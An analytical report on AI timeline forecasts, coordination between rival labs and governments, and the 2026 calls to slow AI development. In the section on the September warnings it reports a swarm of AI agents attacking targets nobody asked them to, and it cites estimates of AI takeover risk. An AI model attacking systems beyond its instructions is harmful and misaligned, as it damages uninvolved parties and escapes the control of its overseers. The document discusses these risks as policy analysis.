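Suppose scientists in both countries have privately warned their governments that racing is dangerous, and that a government without this warning would race. The first government thinks it 80% likely that the second knows about the danger. But the second thinks it only 40% likely that the first knows, so it races. If the first government realises this, it will race too. Both governments know about the danger and would rather hold back, but they race because one doubts that the other knows.

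Game theorists call a fact common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A forecast on every front page is close to common knowledge. This helps rivals coordinate, though it also leads companies to give the forecast more weight than its accuracy deserves, as in Morris and Shin's model.

Rivals who want to slow down together have to settle on when and by how much. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. He called this a focal point, a choice people make because they expect others to make it. A well-known date or a round number in a forecast could be a focal point for AI labs.

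A shared forecast can help rivals coordinate only if they agree about the danger. If one government sees a forecast of superintelligence in 2028 as a warning and the other sees it as a prize, the first will slow down and the second will speed up. They also need a way to check that the other side is holding back, since a country gains nothing by holding back alone. Finally, each has to believe that the other's warning is sincere. A leading lab gains from an agreement that keeps everyone where they are, so its rivals have reason to discount its forecasts.

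### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

Nobody has tested this argument on AI labs. The nearest evidence comes from work in climate economics on how countries can avoid a threshold beyond which damage suddenly becomes catastrophic. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 40 groups of ten students at the University of Magdeburg play a game without telling them it was about the climate.

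Each student had €11 and could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the other ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. A separate €20 kept anyone from ending up in debt. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges and knew they were not binding.

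With the threshold fixed at 150, a student who expects the other nine to buy 135 chips in total can expect to save €15 by buying the last 15 for €6. In other groups, a computerised spinning wheel chose the threshold after the students had bought their chips, and any number from 100 to 200 was equally likely. Once such a group has 100 chips, each further chip cuts the risk of losing €15 by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the usual payment, and €2 to the group as a whole, but the chip costs her €1. Everyone would be better off if they all bought 20 chips, but each student does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others.

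| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average group pledge | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 150, loss €15) | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

Groups that did not know the threshold promised slightly more than the others but bought about half as much. Four of these 20 groups bought enough chips to have a 7% to 20% chance of escaping, but all four lost when the wheel was spun. When the threshold was known, the most common purchase was 15 chips, an equal share of 150 and an obvious focal point. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, a single student had bought far fewer chips than pledged.

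Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm coordination in the experiment. That is encouraging for AI, where experts disagree about how bad a disaster would be. But the students always stood to lose at least €10, whereas some people who make decisions about AI doubt that there is any catastrophic risk.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. They compared five ranges for the threshold, all centred on 150, with ten groups for each range. One more chip is worth €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, to its buyer. An expensive chip costs €1, so buying one pays only if the range is narrower than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

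| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Widening the range by only five chips at either end then made every group fail. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the second paper probably reuses those groups, which would mean the two papers are not independent tests.

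According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later study that reviews these experiments, people still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage.

### When the danger could be years away

Readers of a timeline forecast don't know how long they have, which can affect their choices in much the same way as the students' uncertainty about how much effort they needed. Suppose a lab would lose 15 units in a disaster and loses 1 unit for every month it holds back from training more powerful models. If everyone knew that this training would become disastrous in January 2028, the lab would stop in December 2027.

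Suppose instead that the danger could begin in any of the next 60 months, with equal chances. Carrying on for one more month then saves 1 but adds an expected loss of 15 ÷ 60, or 0.25, so the lab carries on, as does any rival that stands to lose the same amounts. The expected monthly loss rises with each safe month, but reaches 1 only when 15 months of the range are left. As of today, the chance that the disaster comes before then is 75%. If forecasters could narrow the range to 12 months, the expected monthly loss would start at 1.25 and the lab would stop at once.

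The lab counts only its own loss. If a disaster would cause everyone else a loss of 1,000, the rest of the world would want the lab to stop immediately even with the 60-month range, because each month would add an expected loss of about 17. With a wide forecast, what is best for one lab therefore differs from what is best for everybody, as it did for the students when the range of thresholds was wide.

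Published AI dates are much further apart than 12 months, partly because they are for different milestones. AI forecasters also disagree about the odds, whereas the students knew them, as *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), a later threshold study, points out about the early experiments. The same study mentions earlier research on shared resources, in which people who were less sure how much was available tended to overestimate it and take too much. A lab that does not know how much further it can safely go may make the same mistake.

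Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, came closer to the AI question by making players uncertain about when they had to reach the target. This uncertainty made players respond more to what the rest of their group did, and contributions became more polarised. If labs behave the same way, an uncertain date would make them respond more to the first lab that speeds up or slows down.

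Rivals could try to avoid the problem by agreeing on a rule that does not depend on the date, such as a safety check that every new model has to pass. Climate negotiators did something similar in 2009 when they adopted a 2°C limit on global warming, although scientists could not say exactly where the danger began. Countries then pledged too little to meet it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted scientists to set the limit because one chosen by politicians would not be credible. Other countries have to enforce an agreed limit, whereas crossing a real climate threshold causes damage without any enforcement.

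They therefore recommend treaties with penalties. Under the Montreal Protocol, members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so staying out cost more than it saved. They are cautious about relying on better forecasts, because a warning may reduce uncertainty too little to change behaviour, or come when there is little time left to act.

### The warnings of September 2026

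An AI researcher resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 in protest at what he considered reckless safety risks. His X post claiming that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade went viral, according to Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The same week, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" within ten years at 10%, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

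In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

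His plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, as some banks give supervisors, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

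Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI goes wrong, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. In 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models misbehave in ways researchers can study.

Sam Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Forlini reports that Altman also asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown and suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal.

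Neither government welcomed the idea. On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American debate "fear-mongering". George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Forlini that China did not need American permission to speed up or slow down.

Critics of Amodei pointed to his commercial interests. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial races make AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the current race and preparing to go public. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's essay "self-serving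 editorializing" and thought its purpose was to protect a shrinking American lead.

When Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. They did not agree to limit the pace of development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

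Five days later, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord on AI safety. The accord is voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*) and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

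Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase Xi had already used in Washington in September.

### Whether any lab slowed down

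OpenAI had restricted its Astra model in August, before these warnings, although its total use of computing power hardly changed. ABC News reports that Altman also scaled back development in September and wrote that competitive pressure from other American companies should not justify recklessness. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

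Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on making models more capable to alignment projects.

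Anthropic also began to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60–90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is more than four times as long as Anthropic's own wait, probably in large part because a company that waits alone gives up time that its rivals can use.

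Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would use up half of a three-month lead. But readers disagreed about whether the pause was real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the company had also moved researchers to safety work, which takes them away from other projects. Amodei says that embedded evaluators have now started work at Anthropic. If the company lets them publish what they find, they should be able to report whether it changed its schedule.

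No rival had matched Anthropic's pretraining delay by early December. If one does, that would be better evidence of coordination than anything the companies said in September.

### How much the dated warnings caused

Reporters disagree about whether one warning led to the next. Forlini presents the chief executives' appeals as a response to the former researcher's viral post. Berkowitz thinks Amodei's essay was not necessarily a direct response, but expected it to have much the same effect during a surge of anger among the public and in Congress. Amodei cited faster progress and the Hugging Face incident.

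His essay did contain a dated forecast, and the most alarming version of it spread most widely. Amodei wrote that he was worried about what a swarm "could" do in 6–12 months. Axios, summarizing Berkowitz's article, used the nearer end of that range, saying that swarms could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now".

The governments were interested in guardrails before any of these warnings appeared. In May 2026, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on AI guardrails covering biological, nuclear and cyber risks. Salvador (2026) praised this in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, an article for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. The same month, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful AI before its release. In *White House working group on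 AI*, a statement from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, Hardin (2026) credits the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model with changing minds in Washington. Both organisations have a stake in these accounts, but both articles were published four months before Amodei's essay.

The measures that governments agreed on also suggest that they were responding more to incidents than to forecasts. A channel for reporting incidents is a natural response to agents that attack strangers' computers. If governments had been responding to a forecast that humanity might die by 2030, or that AI was improving dangerously fast, they would presumably have agreed on some limit on the pace of development, and they agreed on none at the summit. The September warnings may have added urgency, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials the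 weekend before the summit. But those meetings could have produced the channel without the warnings.

Domestic politics probably also mattered. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the US midterm elections in November had shown how strongly voters feel about AI and had made it easier for politicians to discuss a pause openly. Voters may have heard the extinction warnings, but they also had reasons to care about AI that were unrelated to forecast dates.

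Commercial interest is harder to separate from concern about safety, because the September proposals served both. A common limit would suit a company in the lead. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is also a major customer of Musk's data centres, which gave Musk a reason to be friendly. According to Parekh, Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its delay, so investors did not seem to expect the delay to hurt it much. But one morning's rise is weak evidence of the company's motives, and a lab that feared a disaster would also have wanted the delay.

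Agreement on the danger was partial and fell short of what coordination needs. Xi and Amodei both say that humans must stay in control of AI, but the analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is, and Trump still said that whoever wins with AI wins. American labs have begun to let outside evaluators check their work, but they have no comparable arrangement with Chinese labs. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that the two countries had not yet agreed on how to test models or even on which ones to test.

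The weakest point of Amodei's call for coordination with China was whether it would seem sincere, because he also argued that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. He sees the two positions as compatible, since he wants to slow AI down without letting an authoritarian government take the lead. But to Beijing, the proposal looked like another way to keep China behind. Chinese officials could believe the danger was real and still reject a warning from a competitor who would gain from their agreement.

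### Calls for a pause after the November forecasts

The calls for restraint became stronger in November, after METR's report on faster progress and the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. The best-known call came from Paul Christiano, a former head of the US government's AI Safety Institute who now runs the Alignment Research Center. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. In a podcast interview released on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. He thought the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went at full speed.

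Christiano wants labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. He argues that without that security, a lab that became alarmed during an intelligence explosion could not safely slow down, because China might steal the system and continue. He also doubts that any single current method gives better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

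Christiano's forecast is conditional and comes with a recommendation, and it is closer to the ideal coordination signal than the September warnings were. It gives a probability and a period and states what would change them. Christiano does not run a lab that would gain from a freeze, although he sits on the board of one. But the forecast is still his own estimate. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it fails whenever AI takes longer than expected. By that standard, a pause tied to security is better than one tied to a year.

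Hendrycks went further at the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin 2026) reports that he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Labs could keep selling access to existing models and use the time to make them more secure. He said he used to prefer narrow technical rules but that companies had blocked them for years. He cited the midterms, rather than a forecast, as his reason for acting now.

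Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, propose an international halt to dangerous AI advances in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The halt would last until development can continue without catastrophic risk, and people would keep access to today's safe applications.

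Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote this two weeks after Christiano's interview, and his forecast of a dangerous period ahead is nearly as urgent as Christiano's. The two men disagree mainly about what a slowdown would let rivals do.

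| Who | What they would slow or stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The use of new models to improve later ones, and the overall pace | 60–90 days for each new model, by law |
| Christiano | Improvements to algorithms | Labs can protect their weights and secrets |
| Hendrycks | The largest training runs, with some exceptions | Indefinitely |
| Lifland and colleagues | Frontier development across the industry | An international agreement can follow |
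| Scher and colleagues | Dangerous advances in capability, worldwide | Development no longer carries catastrophic risks |

These proposals also differ in how easily a rival could check them. The largest training runs need huge data centres, which are hard to hide. A better algorithm can come from a few researchers with far less hardware, so outsiders would struggle to confirm that a lab had stopped looking for one. Even a ban on training runs would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" to enforce, according to Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink who spoke on the same panel as Hendrycks. Christiano's plan needs less cooperation from other countries at the start, because a lab can secure its own secrets without a treaty. But the pause that goes with it still depends on rivals believing that the lab has stopped.

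## How forecasters should allow for their own influence

A forecaster who thinks labs or governments may react to the date she predicts has several options. She can publish what she believes and ignore the effects, or keep the forecast to herself. She can shift the date in whichever direction she thinks will do good, or work out which date will still be right once people have reacted to it. She can also publish what she expects under different policies and let readers judge which policy is likely. No one has tested these approaches against each other, so the case for each rests mostly on argument.

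### Publishing one's belief

*AI 2027* takes the simplest approach by stating that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. A footnote, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, notes that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Kokotajlo and colleagues deny doing this and say they hope the events they depict will not happen.

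The main argument for making no allowance is that readers can compare and average honest forecasts, because each number means the same thing. A reader who understands politics better than the forecaster can adjust for the reaction herself. The forecaster's own adjustment might well be worse than none. Economists with decades of data overestimated the effect of central banks' forward guidance on output by a factor of 28. AI forecasters have no comparable data and disagree about whether forecasting early dates speeds AI up or slows it down.

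When people listen to a forecaster, the date she expects may change once she publishes. If she is sure that her warning will persuade governments to pause AI development, she will expect a later date after publishing it than before. If she ignores this effect, she publishes a date that she expects to be wrong. The two dates are practically the same for an unknown blogger, but they may differ for the team behind *AI 2027*, which reached the vice president. Good intentions don't limit the effect, because *AI 2027* can lead a reader to hurry whatever the team hoped.

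### Withholding a forecast

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so it would not cover a mistaken forecast that started a race, but a forecaster can't tell in advance whether her forecast is mistaken.

Timeline forecasts fit two of Bostrom's categories of information hazard. An idea hazard can arise without any technical detail. For example, showing that a nuclear bomb is possible encourages others to build one. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. Bostrom's example is a country that talks constantly about defending itself against viral attacks, and so tells its enemies that viruses are promising weapons. A forecast that AI will automate AI research in 2027 contains no instructions for doing it, but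 a government that has been spending its money on other things could learn from it where its rivals expect to win.

Bostrom also argues that a country with a large military lead may do best to slow its own research. If secrets leak as soon as the lead exceeds about one generation of weapons, working faster will not lengthen the lead but will bring both countries more destructive weapons sooner. Public forecasts that led two rivals to invest more could have the same effect, since neither would gain on the other and both would reach dangerous systems earlier.

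Bostrom lists these hazards without weighing them against the benefits of information, and for AI timelines those benefits go mainly to people outside the labs. Labs have their own forecasts and unreleased models. If independent forecasters stopped publishing, the labs would lose little, but voters and officials would have to rely on the dates that company leaders announce. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts at secrecy often backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may decide it is valuable.

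Withholding only some forecasts would distort the public evidence too. Suppose four of ten careful forecasters expect AI in 2028 and the other six expect it in 2040. If the four keep quiet to avoid starting a race, the average published date moves from about 2035 to 2040, and a government might conclude that it can wait. If readers learn that forecasters withhold early dates, they will start to interpret every silence as an early date.

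A forecaster can also withhold part of what she thinks. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo meant to write predictions all the way to AGI but, in his words, "chickened out" and published only as far as 2026. His account, which a user named Manuel reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum, doesn't mention a fear of influencing anyone, so he seems to have stopped because of nerves rather than caution about information hazards.

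Forecasters could also leave out the drama. Bostrom uses "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid description sets off reactions that a dry one would not. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* in what his co-authors called an engaging style, and its plot includes China stealing an American company's best model. A forecaster who worried about racing could publish the probabilities without a story about two nearly level rivals. But far fewer people would read them, and *AI 2027* probably would not have reached the vice president as a table of probabilities.

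### Shading the number

Shading means publishing a forecast that differs from one's belief because of its expected effect. The argument for it is that if a later date would calm a race and give safety researchers another year, and that year might prevent a catastrophe, one inaccurate number seems a minor harm by comparison. Shading can also be mild. The methods behind the AI Futures Project's November forecast gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and a forecaster with similar results could choose whichever end she thought safer without publishing anything she knew to be false, perhaps without noticing that she was shading.

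A forecaster who shifts her published date to make AI safer first has to know which direction is safer. In the earlier example, each year's change in the published date moves AI's arrival by 0.4 years. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that early dates speed AI up and 40% likely that they slow it down. If she publishes a date six years later than the one she believes, AI arrives 2.4 years later in the first case and 2.4 years earlier in the second, an average delay of less than six months. She has also misled everyone who uses her forecast to plan, because they are relying on a date six years later than her real estimate.

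Shading a forecast also stops working once readers expect it, as with the company that exaggerated its dates to a government. If readers know that a forecaster adds four years, they subtract four, and she has to add more next time.

When some forecasters shade their published dates to influence readers, honest forecasters suffer as well. Suppose a forecaster believes in 2036 and publishes it. Readers who suspect her of moving the date back to calm a race will act on 2032, and those who suspect her of bringing it forward to frighten people will act on 2040. The same honest forecast then leads to plans eight years apart. Shading works only while most forecasters don't do it, because it depends on the trust that the others have earned.

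### Publishing the number that comes true

A forecaster could instead publish the self-consistent number, which is still correct after people have reacted to it. This is honest because she believes the number will be right if she publishes it. Planners also need this number. An official deciding when to train inspectors needs to know when AI will arrive, not when it would have arrived if nobody had published a forecast.

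To allow for her own influence, a forecaster has to know how people will react, and the adjustment may make things worse. If early dates speed AI up, she has to publish a date even earlier than her private estimate, which speeds AI up further. In the earlier example, this turned a private estimate of 2032 into a self-consistent date of 2029.3.

When more than one forecast would be accurate if published, aiming for the best score can lead a forecaster to choose the most dangerous one. Suppose that investors will pay for a crash programme if the published chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027 is 50% or more. The real chance is 80% with the programme and 30% without it, so either number would be accurate if published. But the average squared error would be 0.16 for a forecast of 80% and 0.21 for a forecast of 30%, because an outcome with an 80% chance is easier to predict.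 A forecaster whose reputation depends on her score therefore has an incentive to publish 80%, which makes SAR 50 percentage points more likely than if she published 30%.

The forecaster could choose 30% because it leads to a safer world, and she would still be accurate. But she would be deciding what investors do while appearing only to predict it. She would be more open if she published both forecasts, a 30% chance of SAR without a crash programme and an 80% chance with one.

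### Conditional forecasts

Those two numbers make up a conditional forecast. The most important condition for AI timelines is probably whether the leading companies slow down together. Suppose a forecaster thinks a coordinated slowdown is 25% likely, and gives SAR a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without one and a 10% chance with one. Her overall figure is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 44%. The table shows what might happen to that figure after she publishes it.

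| Effect of publication | SAR by end of 2027 without a slowdown | SAR by end of 2027 with one | Chance of a slowdown | Overall chance of SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 10% | 25% | 44% |
| A slowdown becomes more likely | 55% | 10% | 40% | 37% |
| The race speeds up | 60% | 10% | 25% | 47.5% |

In the second row, the overall figure falls from 44% to 37%, although she has not changed her mind about the technology. Anyone who sees only that figure may think she has become more sceptical. It would have fallen by the same amount if she still thought a slowdown 25% likely and had cut her 55% to 46%. Readers who see all three numbers can tell whether she has changed her view of politics or her view of AI.

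Her 55% and 10% are still correct in the second row, because people reacted by changing which condition applied. Conditioning does not protect her forecast in the third row, where labs read it and hurry, raising the chance of SAR without a slowdown above the figure she published. She could add a condition about how much the labs invest, but each new condition doubles the number of cases, and readers will not follow many of them.

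Sarma and colleagues' RAND report recommends that forecasters organise their work around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. A single 44% forecast for SAR doesn't help an official decide whether to negotiate, but separate forecasts of 55% and 10%, depending on whether negotiations happen, would show that the decision matters a great deal.

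The strongest objection is that a forecast with two branches is harder to remember than a single year. The Australian public forgot the conditions attached to its central bank's date. But publishing only one branch makes the condition even easier to forget, because a number is easier to separate from a condition in brackets than from a second number beside it. Lifland and colleagues put "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in brackets in their November summary, and gave no figure there for what they expected if a slowdown did happen.

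### "If it happens" and "if we do it"

Forecasts of 55% without a slowdown and 10% with one don't show that a slowdown would cut the chance of SAR by 45 points, though an official will naturally read them that way. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of an election. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes even if electing them wouldn't harm the economy, because voters might elect Democrats in response to an economy that is already bad and stays bad.

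Slowdowns are similar, since governments are more likely to demand one when AI is progressing alarmingly fast. Suppose the forecaster thinks fast and slow underlying progress are equally likely.

| Underlying progress | Chance of a slowdown | SAR by end of 2027 without a slowdown | SAR by end of 2027 with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 85% | 12% |
| Slow | 10% | 35% | 2% |

These figures give the conditional forecast above, with a 25% chance of a slowdown and a chance of SAR of 55% without one and 10% with one. But progress was fast in four-fifths of the cases with a slowdown, while in most of the cases without one it was slow anyway. The chance of SAR would be 7% if governments imposed a slowdown regardless of how fast AI was moving, and 60% if they ruled one out. The slowdown therefore lowers the chance by 53 points, eight more than the gap between 55% and 10% suggests.

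The mistake can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose slowdowns had no effect, so SAR had an 85% chance under fast progress and a 35% chance under slow progress whether or not a slowdown happened. The forecaster would correctly report a 75% chance of SAR if a slowdown happened and 55% if it didn't. An official who took these figures as advice would conclude that slowdowns speed AI up.

One remedy is to choose a condition whose cause has nothing to do with the pace of AI. "If a court orders the three largest labs to stop training new models next month" is closer to "if we do it" than "if the labs slow down" is, because judges may act for reasons unrelated to how fast the models are improving. The other is to forecast each row of the table separately, which takes a person a lot of work.

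Alexander thinks AI systems could forecast each combination of relevant factors. Specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and ten yes-or-no factors create only 1,024 combinations, so an AI needs only some extra computing time. A forecaster who includes enough of the relevant factors, and then changes only the policy, gets something close to a causal forecast. Alexander reports that at least one company tries this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

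About a year before Alexander wrote, in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters. The institute is now using Freeciv, a free strategy game, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused.

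Nobody can rerun 2027 to measure a forecast's effect, and AI forecasters do badly on AI progress in particular. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so within months. AI forecasters could also influence events themselves. If companies and ministries privately ask the same few systems when their rivals will reach SAR, they will get similar answers and may guess that everyone else has too. Those answers would then act as a public signal even though nobody had published a forecast.

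### Scoring a forecast whose condition never held

If a slowdown happens, nobody will find out whether the 55% estimate was good. Prediction markets handle this by refunding bets whose condition isn't met. Forecasters can similarly score only the forecasts whose condition was met, along with their estimate of how likely that condition was.

Suppose the forecaster is scored by squared error, where lower is better. If 2027 ends with no slowdown and no SAR, she scores 0.30 for her 55% chance of SAR without a slowdown and 0.06 for her 25% chance of a slowdown. Her 10% chance of SAR with a slowdown isn't scored. If there is a slowdown and no SAR, she scores 0.01 for the 10% and 0.56 for having thought a slowdown unlikely, and the 55% isn't scored.

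With refunds, a forecaster still does best to publish what she would believe if the condition held, because a conditional number affects her score only in that case. But refunds weaken the reward for care. If she carelessly publishes 30% where she should have published 10%, her expected score is worse by 0.04 in the cases where a slowdown happens. Those are only a quarter of cases, so her expected score is worse by 0.01 overall. For a policy with a 1% chance of adoption, the difference would be 0.0004. Scoring therefore does least to encourage care in forecasts about drastic policies, where officials have the least experience to go on.

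Someone also has to decide whether the condition held. Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. If SAR arrives in February 2028, Lifland and colleagues could argue that companies had deliberately slowed down, and a critic could reply that six weeks at one company is not "substantial". This is awkward for forecasters who campaign for a pause, as they do, because a pause would also excuse a missed forecast. They can avoid suspicion by defining a substantial slowdown in advance and asking an outsider to judge whether one occurred.

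A voided forecast can still be partly checked against the predictions behind it. Suppose a slowdown begins in July 2027, and the reasoning behind the 55% implied that AI would be tripling the speed of research by June. If AI was making research only 1.5 times as fast by then, the 55% was probably too high, although nobody can score it. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked a small group of experts what the field should study. Their highest priorities included making forecasts useful for action and checking partly unresolved ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo made this kind of check when they graded *AI 2027* on its predictions for 2025.

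Sarma and colleagues want regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with more weight given to long-range forecasts from people who do well in them. They admit that someone who is good at precise, short-range questions, such as whether an AI will score above 90% on a particular test by a certain year, may be bad at vague, long-range ones, such as when machines will reach human-level general intelligence.

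### Two scenarios with different purposes

The AI Futures Project labelled one of its two main scenarios a prediction and the other a recommendation. The prediction, *AI 2027*, has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one ending first, then added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. The scenario therefore covers both outcomes of the most important condition, whether AI development slows down, though its introduction does not give the probability of either ending.

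The AI Futures Project published the sequel, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is subtitled "Plan A", and the group calls it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, AI companies make their research public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. The group does not expect anyone to adopt the plan, but it presents the effects of adoption as real predictions. *AI 2040* is therefore a long forecast of the "if we do it" kind. It also compares Plan A with four alternatives, which cover the main ways the United States could respond.

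The group argues that most proposals for AI policy would fail "scenario scrutiny", meaning that anyone who tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds will discover side effects its supporters had not mentioned. Writing such a story is also a more honest way to influence people than shading a forecast, because readers can tell what the group wants from what it expects, and can reject the recommendation while still using the forecast.

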